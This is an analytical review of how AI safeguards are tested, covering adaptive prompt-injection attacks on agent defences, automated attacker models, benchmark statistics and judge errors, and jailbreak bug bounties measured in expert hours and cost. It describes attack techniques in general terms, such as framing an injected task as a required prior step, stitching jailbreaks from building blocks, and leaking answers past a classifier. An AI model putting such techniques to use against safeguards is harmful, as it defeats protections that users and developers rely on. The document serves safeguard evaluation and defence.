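Fifteen attempts will succeed more often than one even if the attacker learns nothing from them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

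Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. This is a serious problem for static tests, because a list of attacks that broke last year's model may fail on this year's even if new attacks would break it just as easily. They caution that most pairings had only five contests per scenario and that the defenders had no real tools, so the rates shouldn't be applied to working agents.

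He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defences on small open models. For each defence, they compared the best of several fixed attacks with the best of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points, so the average rise across the two models was about 16 points.

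That gap is much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps partly because they compared against a single fixed template. Even the smaller gap may be too large. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, which would tend to show higher success rates under any attack.

They attribute the failures to what the defences check. All seven judge whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

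### People and programs as attackers

Gradient attacks find adversarial images far better than any person could. Gradients are less useful for text, which can't be changed in tiny steps, and swapping one word can change a model's behaviour a lot or not at all. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and it still often fails. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), GCG had full access to Qwen3-4B and succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a black-box search in which one language model wrote injections for another succeeded 45.2% of the time.

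Human attackers can also exploit how an agent interprets text. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the agent of the user's request, doesn't help against this because the reminder gives the agent another reason to take the step.

In the competition, participants didn't know whether a defence was running, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. They broke all 40 challenges. People also broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. That comparison favours people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred tried. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

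By mid-2026 automated attackers had probably overtaken human ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that OpenAI trained against many defender models at once, using about as much computing power as the later training of its recent products. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios from a 2025 public contest, while people succeeded on 13%. OpenAI ran this test itself, on scenarios that others had already designed, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

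How good the attacking program is matters a great deal. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set sixteen copies of an attacker model to work on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and seeing one another's best attempts. They report the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded within 150 queries:

| Attacker | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
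|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 13% |

With the full budget of 320 queries, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. A tester with only the three weaker attackers would have reported no successful attacks, even though the test was properly adaptive. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, and the attacker's goal was a random harmless action, such as logging a blood pressure reading, which a model may guard against less carefully than a theft. The rates are therefore a better measure of whether the model follows stray instructions than of the danger to a user.

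### Objections to the broken-defence record

Companies rarely rely on a single defence. Microsoft (2025) lists Spotlighting as one layer alongside hardened system prompts and detection tools, so breaking Spotlighting alone doesn't break Microsoft's product. Nasr and colleagues reply that their attacks also got past several filters in combination, but they give no success rates. Their results on Meta-SecAlign are better evidence, because that model is itself a defence and any defence added to it is a second layer. The search succeeded in 96% of cases on Meta-SecAlign alone, 99% with Spotlighting added, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard. A second layer can therefore help, but none of these pairs came close to stopping the attack. Whole production systems also use monitoring and account bans, and testers have attacked some of these systems separately.

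Some of the twelve defences are academic prototypes that a company might have strengthened before selling. But Model Armor is a commercial product, and companies built PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector. The search got past each of these three filters in 90% or more of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most effective filter was academic.

The attackers could make up to 800 queries per case but seldom needed that many. When the search succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini it was between 38 and 110. Even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, the search beat it in 76% of cases on one model. This rose to 95% when the attacker had a full description.

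The budget objection is stronger when applied to feedback, because the search had access to every response and a real injector may see none. But an injector can often practise beforehand. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can buy the same product as the victim can practise in a similar way. An attacker facing a private system that no outsider has seen is much worse off, and the published success rates probably overstate what that attacker could do.

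Finally, a defence that attackers eventually break may still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. In their competition, MELON appeared to cut the share of winning submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. But the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was on. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so who took part and how much they had practised must have affected these figures a lot, which is also a reason to be cautious about the MELON result.

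Whether the extra effort matters depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The first figure supports the claim that a defence will usually stop an attacker who gets one try. That claim is worth making, but most of the twelve designers claimed much more.

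### Defences tested since

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues have kept working on Meta-SecAlign. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), they call it an initial step and expect developers to combine it with filters and limits on what an agent may do. Their adaptive tests use GCG, but results from Hofer and colleagues suggest that GCG is one of the weaker attacks available.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on another trained defence, describes an automated attacker whose reward stayed at zero in most tests, which left it nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness, leaves the run out of its results and claims protection only against static attacks.

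Other designers report good adaptive results. He and colleagues trained a model to check each action against the user's request, and none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. *SpanGuard* (2026) compares two filters under two search methods modelled on those of Nasr and colleagues:

| Defence | Evolutionary search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| SpanGuard | 12.9% | 0.0% |
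| AttriGuard | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Each filter outperforms the other in one comparison. SpanGuard's worst result is better than the other filter's (12.9% against 19.4%), but its designers ran the test themselves, as the designers of the failed image defences had done.

Tests by outsiders are still rare. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permission rules outside the model. On a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. A tailored attack should succeed at least as often as a fixed one, so this one may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template and say that a stronger attack remains to be tried. Code outside the model also did best in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language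 Models* (2026), where a filter in the application was the only one of nine set-ups to withstand an adaptive attacker.

Adversarial training against an attacker that keeps adapting is the most promising approach for defences inside the model, as it was with images. It can go wrong if the attacks are too similar. When He and colleagues trained a model on attacks from an automated attacker, most of those attacks followed two templates, and the success rate of one unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI tried to avoid this by training GPT-Red against many different defenders, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, which GPT-5.6 had not trained on, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an equally strong attacker that used different methods would be a harder test.

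## The case for benchmark scores, and the statistics that limit them

A good adaptive test needs skilled people or an expensive attacker model, and two teams testing the same safeguard will rarely run the same attack. A benchmark gives every system the same test cases and scores the replies by the same rule. Building one takes work, but running it on another model costs little, and anyone with the test cases can check the result.

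Because developers can change safeguards at any time, it helps to have a test that is cheap to repeat. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs its BioTIER benchmark on commercial models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A month-long red-team exercise can't follow changes that fast. Developers can also rerun a benchmark after every update, which should reveal a filter that somebody has switched off by mistake.

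Standard tests would also make products easier to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Existing tests haven't solved this, partly because developers choose different ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

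Failing a benchmark is stronger evidence than passing one. If a filter lets through a jailbreak that has been public for a year, an attacker can copy it, so that failure is enough to show the filter is vulnerable. A safeguard that passes can still fail against adaptive attackers, as happened with the language-model defences that had scored well on static tests.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

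The builder of a benchmark collects requests that a model should refuse, decides whether to present them plainly or inside jailbreaks, and chooses a judge, a person or program that decides whether each reply is harmful. The score is the share of replies that fail or pass.

The choice of attacks and judge can matter as much as the list of requests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The original version applies 16 kinds of attack to them and uses its own classifier as the judge. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests without any attack and uses a different classifier. A model could do well on one version and badly on the other, so a "HarmBench score" means little unless the tester says which version it came from. The lab also marks the benchmark as saturated, so it is no longer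 much use for telling the best models apart.

A benchmark also needs harmless requests, to measure over-refusal. OR-Bench includes harmless requests that sound sensitive, alongside toxic ones that the model should refuse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a simple program that judges replies by looking for refusal phrases. The program gives the same reply the same verdict every time, but it counts a garbled, useless reply to a toxic request as an unsafe answer.

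### Two current benchmarks

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets its attacks from public contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Contestants adapt their attacks to the models they are given, but the stored attacks are static when replayed against later models.

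Two of the benchmarks test whether jailbreaks, some of them spread over several messages, can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt, so lower is better:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The scores don't measure how often an attacker succeeds after repeated tries. If every test case had a 2.9% chance of breaking on each independent try, 50 tries would break 77% of the cases. If instead 2.9% of the cases always broke and the rest never did, 50 tries would break no more cases than one try would. The true figure is probably somewhere between these. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening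 under sustained pressure, and that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released the same day, combines four public benchmarks, including a version of OR-Bench, with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It scores models on how often they refuse harmful requests and how often they comply with harmless requests of the same type, giving more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation.

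A combined score can hide the figure a security reader most wants, which is the share of harmful requests a model answers. Suppose a benchmark gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 72% of harmless ones scores 90. A model that achieves 90% on both also scores 90, although it answers ten times as many harmful requests.

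Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without safety classifiers. This is reasonable, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. But a gap between an open and a closed model may then come from the closed model's filters rather than the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a third ranking, based on how much an attacker would have to spend.

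### What a clean result shows

Suppose a system gives harmful help in response to a share $p$ of some large pool of prompts, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

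If a model passes all n prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that passes them all has an upper bound of 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound is useful, but a system at the bound would still give harmful help about 57 times in every 10,000 such requests.

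A reader may also want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Here $p_u$ is the harm rate if the system is unsafe, $p_s$ is the lower rate if it is acceptably safe, and $n$ is the number of independent prompts. $\Lambda_0$ is the probability of a clean result from the unsafe system divided by its probability from the safe one. A reader multiplies their prior odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$, so a value near 1 means they have learned almost nothing. (Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. The mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check.)

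If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, that is little evidence about whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The result is $(0.999/0.9995)^{520}$, or about 0.77, times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%, down from 50%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a harmful response give a ratio of 0.1, and the chance of the higher rate drops from 50% to 9%.

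The number of prompts needed grows as fast as the harm becomes rarer. To shift the odds tenfold towards safety, when the safe rate is half the unsafe one, a tester needs:

| Harm rate if unsafe | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds under a given testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds of safety if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the rate for requests for help with biological weapons is that low. If it is, Kaur argues, people should ask for another kind of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

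Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. This is correct but easy to misread, because one failure can also be evidence that the system is safe. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% for an unsafe system and 0.5% for a safe one, the unsafe system should fail about five times and the safe one between two and three times. A single failure therefore favours the safe hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of 1.54. If the claim is that the safeguard never fails, one confirmed failure refutes it whatever the rates.

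Sample size also limits how well benchmarks catch regressions, because telling two models apart takes more prompts than bounding the rate for one. By Kaur's calculation, a test with 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. So a benchmark of ordinary size will catch a filter that has stopped working, but when harm rates are this low, it will usually miss a doubling.

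All of this assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. The usual correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to make this correction. Kaur examined nine of their public documents and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none reported with the correlation.

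### Weighing a failed attack of any kind

The same reasoning works for a red-team exercise or an automated attack. Replace $p_u$ with $q_1$, the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and $p_s$ with $q_0$, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If the attack then fails in $n$ independent runs, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

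What matters is how differently the attack performs on the two kinds of system. The table shows the effect of one failed run, for success rates that Kaur made up to illustrate the point:

| Success rate on unsafe systems | Success rate on safe systems | Likelihood ratio after one failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

All three attacks have a high success rate on unsafe systems. If the attack in the top row fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to raise the odds as much if an unsafe system had a harm rate of 0.1% and a safe one had a rate of 0.05%. If the attack in the bottom row fails, the odds don't change, because it is equally likely to fail on safe and unsafe systems. A 90% success rate alone therefore doesn't show which of these attacks a tester used.

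An attack that is too weak has the same defect. $q_1$ was close to zero for the three weaker attacker models that Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini 4 Argon, so those models' failure provided almost no evidence of robustness.

Testers can estimate $q_1$ by running the attack on a system they know is vulnerable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the result. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptably safe.

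In an adaptive attack, a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh copy of the attacker model with no memory of the first. Counting each message as a trial would greatly overstate the evidence from a failed campaign.

### Why the bounds don't cover an attacker who searches

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts drawn the way the tester drew them, and an attacker draws them differently. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter. A test of 520 random prompts will find no failures 95% of the time, and the tester can then correctly report an upper bound of 0.57%. But an attacker who sends 30,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding one that works and can then reuse it, so the failure rate for that attacker's later messages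 is close to 100%.

Real attackers don't search at random, so they usually need far fewer attempts. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a few dozen attempts were often enough.

Kaur generalizes this argument. Passing any number of prompts puts no upper bound on a system's failure rate for a different mix of prompts, unless something links the two mixes. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most of the real messages were ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how closely benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle this.

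### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all from Microsoft, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each test must measure its quantity properly. They found that published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

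The designers of a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But they generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and picked the most harmful-looking one, while they generated only one reply with GCG. If each try has a chance $p$ of producing harmful help, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

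Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each request 50 times, with the setting that controls randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests drew at least one reply judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

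Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had used ten of the requests to test OpenAI's ban on political activities, and reported success rates above 80% against two of its models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

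### Errors by automated judges

Benchmarks produce too many replies for people to read, so another language model usually does the judging. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate. Let $t$ be the share of real breaks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as breaks. On average, the measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true break rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more breaks on the other. In practice, testers found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

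False alarms distort the measured rate most when real breaks are rare. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge recognises 90% of breaks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the reported breaks are false alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, false alarms would make up about two thirds of that score. Missed breaks make the measured rate too low. If a judge misses half of them, finding no breaks in 520 prompts gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

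Automated judges are least accurate on replies to adversarial attacks. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), they are on average only slightly better than a coin flip at assessing these replies, and they overstate the attacks' success compared with human checks. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers that judges have learned to recognise. So a benchmark failure is strong evidence against a safeguard only if a person has read the replies counted as failures. Tests of prompt injection can often avoid this problem by checking whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

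### Training on the test

A safeguard can also pass a public benchmark because its training data included the answers. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a Protect AI detector got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples it hadn't seen, the detector scored zero, catching none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but part of the cause may be that the 200 examples are mostly plain requests, and Protect AI built the detector to spot injections.

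*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares how well safety classifiers handle 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Training on the public prompts may not fully explain the drop, because the new prompts were subtler and hid the harm in context, while the public ones stated it openly. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, since attackers also write new prompts.

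Keeping the test items secret, as Gray Swan does, reduces this risk but makes the benchmark harder to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found the dating-app question because the earlier study had published its prompts. Even well-known public tests can contain serious errors for a long time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are broken. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold the test items and control who sees them, so that outside auditors could read the prompts and the judge's verdicts but developers couldn't train on them.

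## The case for red-team reports: the hours and money needed to break a safeguard

A red-team report can show how much work it takes to make a safeguard fail, while a benchmark score shows how often it fails on prompts written in advance. People who favour red-team evidence expect a good enough expert to get past any safeguard eventually, so they measure how much skilled time and money that takes and ask whether a real attacker would spend as much. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes an expert with power tools needs to open one.

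The UK AI Security Institute said in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. A test of only whether a system can be broken would give all of these systems the same result, although some took minutes to break and others took hours.

Extra effort should matter most to an attacker who needs help many times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that someone making a biological weapon would probably need troubleshooting at one step after another, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down even if a few answers got through. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind, which it calls illustrative.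 The model assumes that success at one step doesn't help with the next, but a universal jailbreak helps with nearly all of them, so red teams mostly look for universal jailbreaks.

Delay can also be useful. The institute points out that any given AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so safeguards on the leading models can't keep it from everyone forever. But they can give governments and others some time to prepare.

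The number of hours a red team needs to break a safeguard describes the work facing an attacker who has to find their own jailbreak. Anyone who gets hold of a finished jailbreak can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it, so the figure is more informative if the developer finds and fixes leaked jailbreaks quickly.

### Anthropic's bounties

Some of the most detailed figures on the effort needed to break a safeguard come from Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers it introduced in early 2025. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution"), a language model turns the list into many example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these examples. One classifier reads each prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

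Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Participants knew how the system was built and had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 a report. From usage logs and participants' own accounts, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

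None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give to count. Nine reports contained answers to more than six.

This is good evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than "thousands of hours without a break" suggests. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to release. One report also seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because the system kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had flagged the answers, but an attacker on a live service would still have received them.

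Money also affected what people tried. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for a specialist with no guarantee of a prize. An automated grader decided which answers counted, and the best reports mostly exploited it. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through length. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

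Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case of one. The 339 people who answered at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

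The two results are consistent. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,570 hours, so one success in 3,700 hours is unsurprising. This calculation generously treats every hour as equal, though an expert may do in an hour what takes a beginner weeks. Anthropic also notes that the public test was easier than a real attack. A grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

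*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to make the model disguise its answers to look innocent on their own, so the new classifier evaluates each answer together with the prompt that produced it. To save money, a very cheap detector screens all traffic using the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial, the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

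Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four designs. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Answer read with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
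| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and none of them found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to be sure. If it were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were as good as the two designs in between, that chance would be nearly 50%. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and prizes along the way, and the four designs did not all guard the same model.

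The two-stage design is a better example of why bounty results can mislead. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who had entered. Outside researchers have broken production systems too, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended ones.

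### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

A bounty adds up the hours of many people with very different skills, whereas the UK AI Security Institute times its own specialists. Its trends report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that its testers attacked to get help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

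That is a large improvement, but it covers only one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team describes a model that took about five hours to break for biology and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The institute found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public contest. It attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers had done on their safeguards.

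The newest figures are for hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the model's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to be as good at hacking as before. The change from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 doesn't show a trend, because the first figure is for biology and the second for hacking.

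OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or 80 years, on a single A100, an older chip. But the size of a search means little without a count of the jailbreaks it found, since a huge search that found hundreds would count against the safeguard.

Hours from different tests are hard to compare even when everyone reports them honestly. In Anthropic's test of its production version, the one person who found a high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736. Either number could be reported as the time needed to break the system, though they differ by a factor of 58. The institute's figures are closer to the time one successful attacker took, so a system with a reported figure of 1,700 hours is not necessarily hundreds of times stronger than one broken in seven.

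Expert hours also leave out the work machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers using an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until one worked. A person may spend only a few hours on an attack like that, but someone without the algorithm would have to build it first.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI tried to estimate the dollar cost of breaking each of four leading models. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a made-up persona, 17 ways of transforming the text and 6 follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million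 ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

Timm and colleagues tried to get help in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they worked in three rounds. A combination had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a domain to reach the second round, then on half of 24 others to reach the third. The third round used all 72 requests for that domain, and they called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of them.

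| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
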